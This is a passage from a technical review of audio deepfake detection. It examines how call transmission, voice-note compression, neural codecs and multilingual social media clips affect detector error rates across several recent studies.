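| Telegram | 19.05% | 11.80% | 8.75% |

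Zoom hardly affected the detector trained on untransmitted speech, while QQ nearly quadrupled its EER. Results on one app therefore don't reliably predict results on another. Training on transmitted speech lowered the EER by about 4 to 7 points on the five apps missing from the training data. This is better evidence of transfer than ADD-C provides. However, the same training made the detector worse on untransmitted speech.

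Training on matched pairs avoided this cost. The detector processes each recording in its original and transmitted versions, and averages its features over each speech sound. The training then minimizes

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}(L_{\text{before}}+L_{\text{after}})+\lambda\,D$$

where the first two terms measure classification errors before and after transmission, *D* is the mean squared difference between the averaged features of the two versions, and *λ* sets its weight. The detector learns to rely on features that a call leaves intact. Matching the features of whole sounds worked better than matching them frame by frame, where codecs do most of their damage.

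The same detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 51.15% on RTCFake before any transmission. The best of eight public training sets gave an EER of 29.56% on this untransmitted speech. New synthesizers and recordings therefore raised the error far more than the calls did, and training on coded versions of old datasets would not fix that.

In RTCFake, a virtual audio device feeds the speech into each app, bypassing the microphone. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) came closer to real fraud in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*. At Microsoft, they had 80 participants act out legitimate and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre. The participants chose their own synthesizers and used at least 16 types of calling device. The fraudulent callers either injected the synthetic speech directly into the call or played it through a loudspeaker. The test set has 1,143 genuine segments, 295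 injected ones and 825 from loudspeakers, and the researchers used none of it for training.

The researchers' best overall detector, built on WavLM, caught 88.2% of the injected speech and 76.3% of the loudspeaker speech at a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures are averages over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. A detector with 3.55 million parameters, compared with 318 million for the WavLM detector, caught 89.4% of the injected speech. The researchers trained both detectors on synthetic speech that they had sent through staged phone calls. Adding about 70,000 of these recordings to the training data improved detection on the acted calls more than adding about 480,000 recordings of genuine speech and copies of it altered by neural codecs and vocoders.

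The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to about 11 genuine segments wrongly flagged as synthetic, and the researchers appear to have set the threshold using the test calls. If the threshold were fixed before testing, the rate could be several times higher or lower.

The detector in the loudspeaker test may also have learned to recognize the loudspeaker rather than the synthesis, because only synthetic speech came through a loudspeaker in both the training and test data. A detector that recognizes loudspeakers might still be useful to a bank, whose customers rarely play recordings over the phone. But it would not help against a fraudster who feeds synthetic speech directly into the call, and it could falsely flag a genuine voice that reaches the phone through a loudspeaker, such as a relative's voice from another call.

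## Detection in compressed voice notes

A voice note is a recorded message sent through a messaging app. It arrives as a complete file, so it has none of the gaps that lost packets leave in a call. But people forward, convert and re-record voice notes, so the file an analyst receives may have been through several phones and more than one codec.

### From the speaker's phone to the analyst's file

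WhatsApp voice messages are mono Ogg files compressed with Opus, according to *Audio messages*, a WhatsApp guide for businesses updated in July 2026. Opus combines SILK, a speech codec from Skype, with CELT, a general audio codec. It can carry anything from narrowband speech to stereo music with frequencies up to 20,000 hertz, according to *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance*. The codec alone therefore doesn't determine how much detail survives compression.

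The bitrate, the amount of data per second of sound, matters more, but WhatsApp's guide doesn't give one. Other sources give different figures. *How to reduce voice note file size for messaging apps*, a help page from the software vendor JAD Apps, puts it at about 32 kilobits per second (kbps), and other estimates are nearer 16. *Speaker's identification across recording modalities*, by Cenceschi, Meluzzi and Nese, lists 64 kbps for messages from 2019. An analyst can calculate a particular file's bitrate from its size and duration. For example, a 60-second note of 120,000 bytes holds 960,000 bits, which is 16 kbps.

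The phone's microphone and software also alter the voice. Özel (2025), in *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones*, recorded 45 men holding an "ah", using a separate microphone and a WhatsApp voice note at the same time. The average pitch hardly changed, but shimmer, the variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, rose from 2.64% to 6.19%, above the analysis software's reference limit of 3%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the Opus codec from that of the phone's microphone, and the phone was an iPhone 6s, an old model.

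Formants, the resonances of the voice, may survive compression better. Cenceschi and colleagues recorded 12 Italian students in a soundproof room, in WhatsApp messages from their bedrooms and over the phone. The first two formants of their vowels were similar in the WhatsApp messages and the studio recordings, but differed more in the phone calls. The formant measurements that Sukhdeve and colleagues tested on phone lines may therefore also work on voice notes, but Cenceschi and colleagues did not test synthetic speech.

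Özel assumes that the recipient gets the exact file the sender's phone made. This is plausible, because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its servers can't open a note and compress it again. Forwarding a note within the app therefore need not change the sound. Converting it to another format or posting it on another platform can compress it a second time. If someone plays the note aloud and records it on another phone, the new file also contains the loudspeaker's distortion, the room's echo and the effects of the second phone's noise suppression.

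In *File Structure Analysis of Media Files Transmitted and Received Over WhatsApp*, Risemberg, Grigoras and Smith (2021) compared hundreds of images and audio files before and after sending, and found metadata and traces of compression that an examiner can link to the app. Businesses that receive a voice note through WhatsApp's developer interface also get a flag for recordings made in the app and a SHA-256 hash, a string calculated from the file's contents. An analyst can use the hash to check whether a copy has been changed, but a matching hash doesn't show that a person spoke the words.

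Re-recording a voice note loses some of the sound and creates a new file with its own metadata and hash, so the analyst can't use these to check the original. It is therefore worth asking the first recipient for the copy on their phone before running a detector.

### How errors grow as the bitrate falls

In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested seven published detectors on compressed speech without retraining them. They used the evaluation sets of ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and FoR ("Fake or Real"), a 2019 collection of human and synthetic speech. They compressed both genuine and synthetic clips and kept the original labels, so compressed human speech still counted as genuine.

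For conventional compression, MP3, AAC or Opus was chosen at random for each clip at each of four bitrates. The table gives the equal error rates (EERs) on In-the-Wild for four detectors with self-supervised encoders. The other three detectors had EERs above 36% before any compression.

| Detector | Uncompressed | 96 kbps | 48 kbps | 24 kbps | 12 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.46% | 9.22% | 9.91% | 13.32% | 27.43% |
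| W2V2-AASIST | 9.61% | 9.97% | 10.23% | 12.67% | 18.36% |
| MMS-300M | 2.50% | 2.45% | 2.61% | 3.99% | 19.25% |
| XLS-R-2B | 1.32% | 1.37% | 1.50% | 1.71% | 6.18% |

Most of the performance loss occurs below 24 kbps, so the uncertainty about WhatsApp's bitrate matters. XLS-R-SLS would probably lose only a few points at 32 kbps, but it could lose many more at 16 kbps. The 12 kbps figures may overstate the loss for Opus, which preserves speech much better than MP3 at such low rates. The paper doesn't report the three codecs separately.

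The loss of accuracy from compression also depends on the recordings. XLS-R-2B performs well on In-the-Wild at 24 kbps, but its EER on FoR rises from 1.01% to 9.80% at the same bitrate and to 35.67% at 12 kbps.

Li and colleagues found that Opus still impaired detection at 256 kbps, but in Abdullah and colleagues' study, 96 kbps made little difference to most detectors. The studies may disagree because Li and colleagues discuss accuracy, which depends on a threshold chosen beforehand, as an analyst's verdict does. The EER doesn't depend on a threshold chosen beforehand, so the bitrate table may understate the errors in practice.

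### Neural codecs and false alarms

Abdullah and colleagues also passed every clip through seven neural codecs, producing 1.1 million compressed recordings that they called ANC-Spoof (Audio Neural Codec-Spoof). The codecs range from DAC, a general-purpose codec, to WavTokenizer, which they describe as focused on speech generation. Each cell in this table gives the EER on uncompressed speech, followed by the average EER across the seven codecs.

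| Detector | Codec output labelled synthetic in training | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | FoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | No | 0.83% → 7.54% | 43.02% → 38.33% | 44.13% → 24.13% |
| XLS-R-SLS | No | 0.24% → 6.21% | 7.46% → 25.43% | 10.16% → 38.57% |
| CLAD | No | 1.11% → 6.94% | 36.35% → 35.60% | 40.76% → 47.24% |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | No | 3.81% → 9.28% | 37.48% → 35.94% | 38.95% → 45.67% |
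| W2V2-AASIST | Yes | 3.81% → 17.59% | 9.61% → 23.78% | 0.67% → 34.31% |
| MMS-300M | Yes | 0.69% → 29.47% | 2.50% → 38.43% | 2.31% → 28.45% |
| XLS-R-2B | Yes | 0.15% → 30.23% | 1.32% → 27.77% | 1.01% → 51.20% |

XLS-R-2B, which Hoang and Le also tested on Vietnamese dialects, is nearly perfect on uncompressed FoR speech but much less accurate after neural compression. Its EER on the compressed speech ranges from 29.22% with DAC to 64.83% with WavTokenizer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

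Abdullah and colleagues blame the way developers make training data. Many of the newest synthesizers are proprietary, so researchers can't generate large amounts of speech with them. Instead they pass genuine speech through a neural codec and label the result synthetic, as Phukan and colleagues did for SEA-CF. This can help detectors recognize speech from codec-based synthesizers. On two collections of such speech, XLS-R-2B, which was trained this way, had EERs of 3.67% and 3.64%, compared with 24.26% and 31.32% for XLS-R-SLS, which wasn't.

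A detector that trains on these labels can learn to treat traces of a codec as a sign of synthetic speech. This rule fails on genuine speech sent through a neural codec, as King's argument about codec residue implies. A detector that relied on this rule alone would give genuine and synthetic speech similar scores after compression, and its EER would approach 50%. XLS-R-2B's average EER of 51.20% on FoR fits this explanation.

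The explanation is clearer than the evidence from comparing detectors. On FoR, XLS-R-SLS has a higher EER than two of the three detectors trained on codec output. Those three do clearly worse than the other four only on ASVspoof 2019, where the other four have an advantage because detectors like them are usually trained on it. The seven detectors also differ in size and training data. Training one network twice, with and without the codec output, would show how much the labels contribute.

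Abdullah and colleagues also conclude that the detectors often misclassify compressed genuine speech as synthetic, but they report only EERs. An EER can rise because genuine speech looks more synthetic, because synthetic speech looks more genuine, or both. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separated these effects by compressing one class at a time. If *B* is a set of genuine recordings, *S* a set of synthetic ones and *C* the codec, they measure

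$$H_1=\text{EER}\big(C(B),\,S\big),\qquad H_2=\text{EER}\big(B,\,C(S)\big)$$

A high *H*₁ means compressed genuine speech is hard to tell from uncompressed synthetic speech. A high *H*₂ means compression has weakened the signs of synthesis.

With AASIST as the detector, the codecs DAC and EnCodec gave a high *H*₁ and a low *H*₂ at low bitrates. Inside the network, DAC compression moved genuine speech close to the region occupied by synthetic speech, but hardly moved synthetic speech towards genuine speech. AASIST was not trained on codec output labelled "synthetic", the method that Abdullah and colleagues criticize, so heavy neural compression can make a human voice look artificial even without such training. One codec in the study showed the opposite pattern, with a low *H*₁ and a high *H*₂.

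These neural codec results are mostly relevant to future voice notes, because WhatsApp currently uses Opus, a conventional codec. The distinction matters when choosing a detector because XLS-R-2B has the worst average of all under neural codecs on FoR, but the lowest EER of the seven detectors on In-the-Wild at every bitrate tested with conventional codecs.

### Why AASIST improves on FoR

AASIST unexpectedly has a lower EER on compressed FoR clips than on the originals. Its EER is 44.13% on the original clips, 16.12% after conventional compression at 96 kbps and 26.80% at 12 kbps. Every neural codec also lowers it, to between 20% and 31%.

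Compression must have removed or changed something that was causing AASIST to misclassify clips, because it can't add evidence about where a voice came from. The codec processes every clip without using its label. The errors could have come from a difference in how FoR's creators prepared the genuine and synthetic files, such as very faint sound at high frequencies, which lossy codecs tend to discard. A step that accompanies compression could also be responsible for the change, such as an adjustment to volume or sampling rate, or the short silence that some encoders add at the start of a file.

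The sound changes little at 96 kbps, which makes the second kind of explanation plausible. Abdullah and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they could test that explanation by running the clips through the same file conversions without the codec. At 12 kbps the codec probably also removes useful evidence, which would explain why the EER rises again.

Compressing audio is still not a useful way to prepare it for detection. On In-the-Wild, AASIST's EER was still 43% after compression at 96 kbps, and on ASVspoof 2019 every form of compression made its EER worse. The FoR result is better evidence that AASIST's original score on that dataset reflects something other than its ability to recognize synthetic speech.

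### Training a detector to ignore the codec

To reduce the false alarms, Abdullah and colleagues trained a detector called PCL-NET on pairs of recordings. Each pair contains a genuine or synthetic clip and a copy of it that has been through a neural codec. Both have the same label, so traces of the codec no longer help the detector predict the label.

An XLS-R encoder turns the original clip into numbers *z* and its copy into *z*ᶜ. Training then minimizes

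$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+0.7\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i-z_i^{c}\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes wrong classifications of either version. The second, the consistency loss, adds up the absolute differences between each clip's numbers and its copy's, then averages these sums over the *N* clips. If a clip gave (2, 5) and its copy (3, 3), the difference would be 1 + 2 = 3.

Abdullah and colleagues report an average EER of 12.77% for PCL-NET under neural compression, compared with 28.67% for the seven published detectors. A fairer comparison is with the same network trained only on uncompressed speech, whose results average 24.1%. The gain of about 11 points comes almost entirely from FoR:

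| Training data | In-the-Wild, uncompressed | In-the-Wild, MP3/AAC/Opus at 24 kbps | In-the-Wild, neural codecs | FoR, uncompressed | FoR, neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed speech only | 8.28% | 10.94% | 23.53% | 11.35% | 41.93% |
| Pairs from one codec (Higgs V2) | 7.28% | 9.53% | 19.34% | 5.65% | 30.93% |
| Pairs from all seven codecs | 18.04% | 18.75% | 23.44% | 2.24% | 9.82% |

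On the In-the-Wild dataset, training on all seven codecs lowered the EER under neural compression by only 0.09 percentage points and more than doubled it on uncompressed clips. It also raised the EER at 24 kbps from 10.94% to 18.75%. Current voice notes probably use a bitrate close to this, so for recordings like those in In-the-Wild, this training would make detection worse today.

The version trained on Higgs V2 alone did better on In-the-Wild in all three conditions. On the six codecs it had not trained on, its EER averaged 20.4% on In-the-Wild and 30.1% on FoR, compared with 24.9% and 40.7% for the network trained on uncompressed speech, which suggests that the training carries over to unfamiliar neural codecs. Results for the version trained on all seven codecs can't show this, because it was tested on the same codecs it trained on.

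How much of the gain comes from the consistency loss is unknown, because the comparison network was trained with neither the loss nor compressed speech. Adding correctly labeled compressed speech alone might produce much of the gain. In RTCFake, however, Xue and colleagues found that similar training on matched pairs beat training on transmitted speech alone.

Training a detector to ignore codecs may also make it worse at recognizing speech from codec-based synthesizers. On CodecFake+, a collection of such speech, PCL-NET's EER rose from 21.81% to 31.28% after training on all seven codecs, but on a second collection it fell from 29.39% to 23.09%. XLS-R-2B's EER is under 4% on both collections, so an operator who switched from it to PCL-NET to reduce false alarms would miss many more clips from these synthesizers.

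### Echo and compression in genuine recordings

A genuine voice note recorded in an echoing room already contains reverberation when Opus compresses it. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) tested artificial versions of this and other everyday combinations of effects on a detector from Resemble AI, where they work. Their program applied two or three effects in a row and recorded how each one changed the detector's score, which runs from 0 for genuine to 1 for synthetic.

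Reverberation followed by Opus compression raised one genuine clip's score by 0.99, from almost certainly human to almost certainly machine-made. Reverberation contributed 0.78 of the increase and Opus 0.21. At a threshold of 0.5, the reverberation alone would have caused a false alarm.

In another genuine recording, simulated room sound added 0.16 to the score, automatic volume control added 0.13, and MP3 compression then added 0.51. Müller and colleagues believe the volume control made the signal more sensitive to MP3 compression. If they are right, testing a detector on each effect separately would miss the problem. A voice note could easily undergo all three if someone records it in a bare room and later converts it to MP3.

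The program discarded combinations that made the words hard to recognize or the voice too different from the original. Of 17,405 candidates, 4,847 remained. The 100 largest changes in score were all in genuine clips. Müller and colleagues suspect that the combined effects resemble the glitches of early text-to-speech systems, but they don't know why some combinations work so much better than others.

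The experiment tested one commercial detector on eight clips. Only four were genuine, and those came from the M-AILABS audiobooks. The program searched for the largest changes, so the 0.99 is an extreme case and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary voice notes cause false alarms. The example is believable because employees have little reason to exaggerate a fault in their own company's product, but the paper also presents the company's remedy favourably. Müller and colleagues describe retraining the detector on the combinations they found but give no error rates from before and after.

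### Codecs that preserve the evidence

Retraining has to be repeated for every detector. Kim and colleagues propose changing the codec instead, so that compressed speech keeps the differences that detectors rely on. They froze the 74 million parameters of the DAC codec and added trainable modules with 1.3 million parameters to its encoder and decoder. The modules adjust the signal before and after compression without changing the compressed data's format or nominal bitrate.

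During training, AASIST judges the rebuilt speech. Part of the training objective is

$$L_{\text{det}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;m-y_i\,\bar{s}(\hat{x}_i)\big)$$

where *x̂*ᵢ is the rebuilt recording and *s̄* is AASIST's score, rescaled so that the threshold lies at 0 and higher means more genuine. The label *y*ᵢ is 1 for genuine speech and −1 for synthetic speech, and the margin *m* is 0.5. A genuine recording with a score of 0.2 after compression costs 0.3, and one with a score of 0.7 costs nothing. Other terms keep the sound close to the original and preserve AASIST's internal features.

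At 0.5 kbps, the new codec lowered AASIST's EER on ASVspoof 2019 from 63.47% to 13.66%. EER also fell for two detectors that were not used to train the codec, from 45.93% to 14.78% for AASIST-L, a close relative of AASIST, and from 25.74% to 13.20% for RawNet2. The codec scored about the same on automatic measures of sound quality as a version that Kim and colleagues had trained for quality alone.

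These gains occur at a bitrate far below any estimate for WhatsApp, where the original codec severely degrades detection. Even with the new codec, AASIST's EER is many times higher than on uncompressed speech. At higher bitrates there is less room for improvement. In Abdullah and colleagues' study, ordinary DAC raised AASIST's EER on ASVspoof 2019 only from 0.83% to 1.62%.

Kim and colleagues trained and tested the codec only on ASVspoof 2019, and all three detectors are similar networks that work on the raw waveform. It is not yet known whether the codec would help a detector with a self-supervised encoder, or preserve evidence from current synthesizers. Messaging companies would also have to adopt it, and both the sender's and the recipient's app would need the new modules for the full benefit.

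A deeper problem is that the training objective rewards the codec for making genuine speech score as genuine and synthetic speech score as synthetic, rather than for preserving the evidence in the recording. The codec could learn to recognize synthetic speech and exaggerate the features that AASIST relies on. The improvement with RawNet2 suggests that the codec does more than exploit quirks of AASIST, but the two detectors may share some weaknesses. If the codec misclassified a real person's unusual voice or accent as synthetic, it could add misleading evidence to the recording before any analyst received it. Researchers could test for this by sending genuine speech from many speakers outside ASVspoof through the codec and comparing false alarm rates before and after.

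## Detection in social media clips in 14 languages

Usually nobody knows which synthesizer made a social media clip, whether someone added music, or how many times it was compressed. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Current Speech Deepfake Detection Methods Generalize*, collected such clips in a dataset called ML-ITW (Multilingual In-the-Wild), released in March 2026 and later revised. It contains 28.39 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages, from Bilibili, Douyin, Facebook, Rednote, TikTok, X and YouTube. All eleven detectors they tested on it had equal error rates (EERs) of 40% to 50%, close to guessing.

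### How the researchers labelled the clips

Li and colleagues looked for synthetic speech in the voices of politicians and celebrities, then for genuine interviews and speeches by the same people. They counted a video as synthetic if it included a statement that AI had generated the audio, or if the words clearly clashed with the person's identity, known views or situation. They checked the genuine recordings against verified speeches and dropped doubtful cases. They then cut the videos into clips of about four seconds, which gave 18,168 genuine and 6,361 synthetic clips.

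Labels based on context can be wrong. A comedian's impression of a politician could meet the second condition even though a person spoke every word, and so could a genuine speech that someone cut and rearranged. The paper does not report how many clips were labelled this way. A video that is openly AI-generated may also include a real presenter's voice, and Li and colleagues do not describe checking the individual clips after cutting them from the videos.

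### Eleven detectors

The researchers used each detector's published weights where they could and otherwise trained it on ASVspoof 2019. The last three detectors in the table are audio language models.

| Detector | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | EER, In-the-Wild | EER, ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 7.89% | 51.47% | 48.84% |
| RawNet2 | 6.02% | 44.90% | 47.59% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.92% | 33.19% | 42.12% |
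| LibriSeVoc | 36.55% | 26.22% | 42.00% |
| AASIST | 1.89% | 52.13% | 41.85% |
| XLSR+AASIST | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.45% | 5.06% | 40.49% |
| XLSR+SLS | 40.45% | 47.85% | 48.83% |
| ALLM4ADD | 0.43% | 26.99% | 43.70% |
| HoliAntiSpoof | 1.11% | 18.51% | 42.45% |
| FT-GRPO | 0.52% | 26.97% | 50.03% |

XLSR+AASIST, Tak and colleagues' design, has nearly the highest EER on ML-ITW, despite having the lowest on ASVspoof 2019 and a strong result on In-the-Wild, which also consists of clips from the internet.

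The figures for XLSR+SLS are probably wrong. In a study of compressed speech, Abdullah and colleagues used the developers' weights and got an EER of 0.24% on the original ASVspoof 2019 recordings and 7.46% on In-the-Wild. A 40-point gap on the same benchmark suggests a set-up problem, such as the wrong weights or badly prepared input. Reversed scores can't explain it, because they would have turned 0.24% into 99.76%. The detector's result on ML-ITW is therefore not reliable enough to use. XLSR+AASIST shows no sign of such a problem, since its EERs on the two older datasets are similar to those in other studies.

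A later test makes two other explanations for the near-random results less likely: that many labels are wrong, or that the platforms have destroyed the evidence. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, ran their company's commercial detector on all 24,529 clips and got an EER of 11.05%. They say they did not tune it for any benchmark, but they don't disclose its training data, which could include some of these public videos. The detector still missed 21% of the synthetic clips at its normal threshold, so it can't simply have memorized the dataset.

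### Good ranking with a failed threshold

With an EER of 7.25%, XLSR+AASIST could have classified about 93% of the In-the-Wild clips correctly, but at the threshold that Li and colleagues used, its accuracy was only 56.03%. The paper also gives its F1 score, which combines hits and errors, as 62.75%. Together, the two figures reveal which kind of error dominated. If *H* is the number of synthetic clips that the detector caught and *E* is the number of wrong verdicts of both kinds, then

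$$F_1=\frac{2H}{2H+E},\qquad\text{so}\qquad H=\frac{F_1\,E}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that In-the-Wild has 19,963 genuine and 11,816 synthetic clips. At 56.03% accuracy, the detector misclassified about 13,970 clips, and the formula gives about 11,770 synthetic clips caught. It therefore missed only 0.4% of the synthetic clips but flagged about 70% of the genuine ones as synthetic. The detector ranked the clips well, but its threshold was poorly placed for this dataset.

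Zhou and Wang measured the same failure directly. Their copy of the detector had an EER of 0.21% on part of ASVspoof 2019 and 11.2% on In-the-Wild. When they kept the threshold from ASVspoof 2019, the detector flagged 78.7% of the genuine In-the-Wild clips as synthetic and missed 0.3% of the synthetic ones.

They also tried to correct the threshold without labelled recordings. One method treats the quarter of clips that look most genuine as genuine and the quarter that look most synthetic as synthetic, then places the threshold between them. This reduced false alarms on In-the-Wild to 47.3%. On a subset of ASVspoof 2021, where 96% of the recordings are synthetic, the same method labelled every recording genuine. Even the quarter that looked most genuine was mostly synthetic there, so the threshold was misplaced.

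On ML-ITW, the accuracy and F1 score of XLSR+AASIST imply that it flagged about 97% of the genuine clips as synthetic and missed 3% of the synthetic ones. The failure resembles the one on In-the-Wild, but moving the threshold would not help here, because an EER of 49.40% means that the detector's scores barely separate synthetic clips from genuine ones.

### Eight training sets

Li and colleagues also trained XLSR+AASIST on eight datasets in turn, with the same settings each time. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy and F1 score, as above.

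| Training set | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | EER, In-the-Wild | EER, ML-ITW | False alarm rate, ML-ITW | Miss rate, ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpoofCeleb | 20.79% | 3.59% | 27.65% | 2% | 71% |
| SpeechFake (English and Chinese) | 10.55% | 2.62% | 32.92% | 36% | 30% |
| CD-ADD | 9.59% | 9.53% | 35.12% | 1% | 94% |
| Codecfake | 1.99% | 5.06% | 35.89% | 48% | 25% |
| FSW | 49.45% | 47.98% | 36.79% | 1% | 92% |
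| ASVspoof 5 | 16.91% | 14.39% | 42.89% | 0.3% | 96% |
| DFADD | 16.04% | 11.81% | 45.28% | 98% | 1% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% | 97% | 3% |

Changing the training data lowered the EER on ML-ITW by up to 22 points, far more than changing the detector did. But even the best version, trained on SpoofCeleb, missed 71% of the synthetic clips at its threshold. The same network classified almost everything as synthetic after training on DFADD and almost everything as genuine after training on ASVspoof 5, so a user who doesn't know the training data can't predict which error to expect.

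FSW, short for Fake Speech Wild, is the only one of the eight that consists of social media clips. A detector trained on it performed close to chance on the English clips of In-the-Wild, but did better on ML-ITW than one trained on ASVspoof 2019. FSW is in Chinese, as are almost half the synthetic clips in ML-ITW, and the two datasets share three platforms. Either overlap could explain the better result on ML-ITW.

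*Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FSW, suggests that language was not the main factor. The dataset contains 254 hours of speech from Bilibili, Douyin, YouTube and the audio platform Ximalaya, and the paper tests an XLS-R and AASIST detector on it after training on different public datasets. The detector's EER was 32.51% after training on ASVspoof 2019, which is in English. Training on CFAD, which matches the clips' language (Mandarin) and includes MP3 and other compressed speech, did not help, with an EER of 33.62%.

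Training on Codecfake, which contains English and Mandarin speech rebuilt by neural codecs, lowered the EER to 21.82%. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the FSW clips come from synthesizers based on audio language models. But Codecfake has about 29 times as many training clips as ASVspoof 2019, so its size may account for some of the improvement.

Training on all three public datasets gave an EER of 17.23%, and adding about 20,000 FSW clips from other accounts reduced it to 12.55%. Adding noise, music and room echo to the public data as well reduced it to 11.58%. Recordings from the platforms were useful, though they probably also introduced the detector to some of the synthesizers in the test.

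### Which languages are hard

Li and colleagues broke down the results of three detectors by language. The table adds the results of the commercial detector ARCAS 290M and the number of clips, both from Selvarajan and colleagues.

| Language | Genuine clips | Synthetic clips | AASIST | ML_SSLFG | ALLM4ADD | ARCAS 290M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,399 | 3,074 | 51.99% | 39.30% | 49.46% | 12.26% |
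| English | 6,931 | 1,598 | 33.66% | 44.99% | 45.76% | 9.14% |
| Hindi | 292 | 358 | 37.38% | 42.77% | 46.89% | 15.17% |
| German | 704 | 356 | 40.68% | 52.47% | 39.28% | 18.58% |
| Japanese | 1,292 | 277 | 40.08% | 50.17% | 46.82% | 7.21% |
| Turkish | 412 | 176 | 38.09% | 42.02% | 40.42% | 26.14% |
| Spanish | 480 | 166 | 34.97% | 66.26% | 37.66% | 2.41% |
| Korean | 818 | 110 | 47.29% | 35.52% | 51.95% | 15.30% |
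| Portuguese | 911 | 108 | 39.83% | 35.21% | 49.48% | 28.66% |
| French | 195 | 61 | 16.40% | 80.42% | 42.97% | 14.75% |
| Russian | 329 | 44 | 9.10% | 34.07% | 47.33% | 28.49% |
| Ukrainian | 73 | 17 | 53.87% | 58.86% | 50.06% | 0.00% |
| Hebrew | 36 | 13 | 45.30% | 1.39% | 43.81% | 0.00% |
| Hungarian | 296 | 3 | 4.73% | 33.39% | 35.31% | 4.01% |

Different detectors have trouble with different languages. Russian is one of the easiest for AASIST and one of the hardest for ARCAS 290M. Spanish is easy for ARCAS 290M, but ML_SSLFG does worse than guessing on it. If some languages were simply harder than others, their order of difficulty should be roughly similar across detectors.

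ML_SSLFG's EER of 1.39% in Hebrew is based on very little speech. The calculation gives this figure, half of 1/36, if the detector misjudges one of the 36 genuine clips and none of the 13 synthetic ones. The synthetic clips last about four seconds each, less than a minute in total, and could all come from one video.

In French, the same detector's scores were mostly reversed, with an EER of 80.42%. Flipping the scores would lower the EER to about 20%, so ML_SSLFG responds to some difference between the genuine and synthetic French clips. That difference may be unrelated to synthesis. For example, the genuine clips might come from older, heavily compressed interviews and the synthetic ones from a single clean video.

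ALLM4ADD's results vary least across languages, which Li and colleagues suggest is because audio language models smooth out differences between languages. A simpler explanation is that it performs close to chance in nearly every language, like the steadiest detectors on ADD-C. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples in some languages make the results by language less reliable.

### Platform, speaker and synthesizer

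The share of synthetic clips differs greatly between platforms. It is 86% for Douyin and 8% for YouTube. Labelling every clip from Douyin, Rednote, TikTok and Facebook synthetic and all the others genuine, without listening to any of them, would give a false alarm rate of 27% and a miss rate of 37%. The average of the two, 32%, is lower than the EER of any of the eleven detectors.

The eleven detectors were not trained on ML-ITW, so they can't have learned this link between platform and label. The imbalance can still distort their EERs. If YouTube's compression makes speech seem more synthetic to a detector, the EER rises because most YouTube clips are genuine, and the same effect on Douyin would lower it. A detector trained on part of ML-ITW could learn to use the platform as a shortcut.

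Results within each platform avoid this problem. ARCAS 290M had EERs between 5.25% on TikTok and 15.46% on Facebook, so it was not relying only on differences between platforms. But a platform effect can easily be mistaken for a language effect. ARCAS 290M flagged 9.1% of the genuine Chinese clips, the highest rate for any language. It flagged 12.8% of the genuine clips on Bilibili but only 1.9% on Rednote and 0.5% on Douyin, which are also Chinese platforms. The cause is more likely something about the Bilibili clips, perhaps background music on a few channels, than the language.

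Selvarajan and colleagues also tested ARCAS 290M on ShiftySpeech, a dataset whose synthetic clips are genuine speech from different sources passed through the same 12 neural vocoders. The model's EER was 0.28% for podcasts, 0.38% for audiobooks and 5.42% for YouTube recordings, although the language (English) and the vocoders were the same for all three.

The synthesizers in ML-ITW cannot be compared in this way, because the dataset card, *ML-ITW*, lists the speaker, language, platform and label of each clip but not the synthesizer, which the collectors could rarely have known. As in LRLspoof, a result for one language may therefore mainly reflect one program. Testers can, however, use the speaker names to check whether a few people account for a result.

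### XMAD-Bench

*XMAD-Bench*, a 2025 dataset from the University of Bucharest that appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, also changes several conditions at once, but the researchers chose and documented them. It has 668.8 hours of speech in Arabic, English, German, Mandarin, Romanian, Russian and Spanish. For each language, the researchers trained detectors on genuine speech from Common Voice and on copies made with two synthesis methods. They then tested the detectors on new speakers, first with the same source of genuine speech and the same two methods, and then with a different source and different methods.

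Every synthetic clip copies the words and voice of a genuine one. The researchers trimmed the silence from both ends of all clips. The table gives the EERs of four of the six detectors in the second test, averaged over three training runs. ResNet-50 and AST analyse a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and the other two use pretrained speech encoders.

| Language | ResNet-50 | AST | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
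|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.16% | 8.68% | 3.72% | 16.44% |
| Spanish | 4.07% | 5.73% | 4.76% | 8.37% |
| English | 45.53% | 28.52% | 28.77% | 8.38% |
| Russian | 69.11% | 32.26% | 35.66% | 2.22% |
| Mandarin | 20.50% | 23.20% | 25.43% | 19.01% |
| Romanian | 13.83% | 13.25% | 12.09% | 2.17% |
| Arabic | 68.50% | 26.68% | 25.81% | 37.74% |

In the first test, all four detectors had EERs below 1% in every language. They had learned to separate real and synthetic speech, so the losses come from the new conditions. ML-ITW can't be used to show this because it has no training set of its own.

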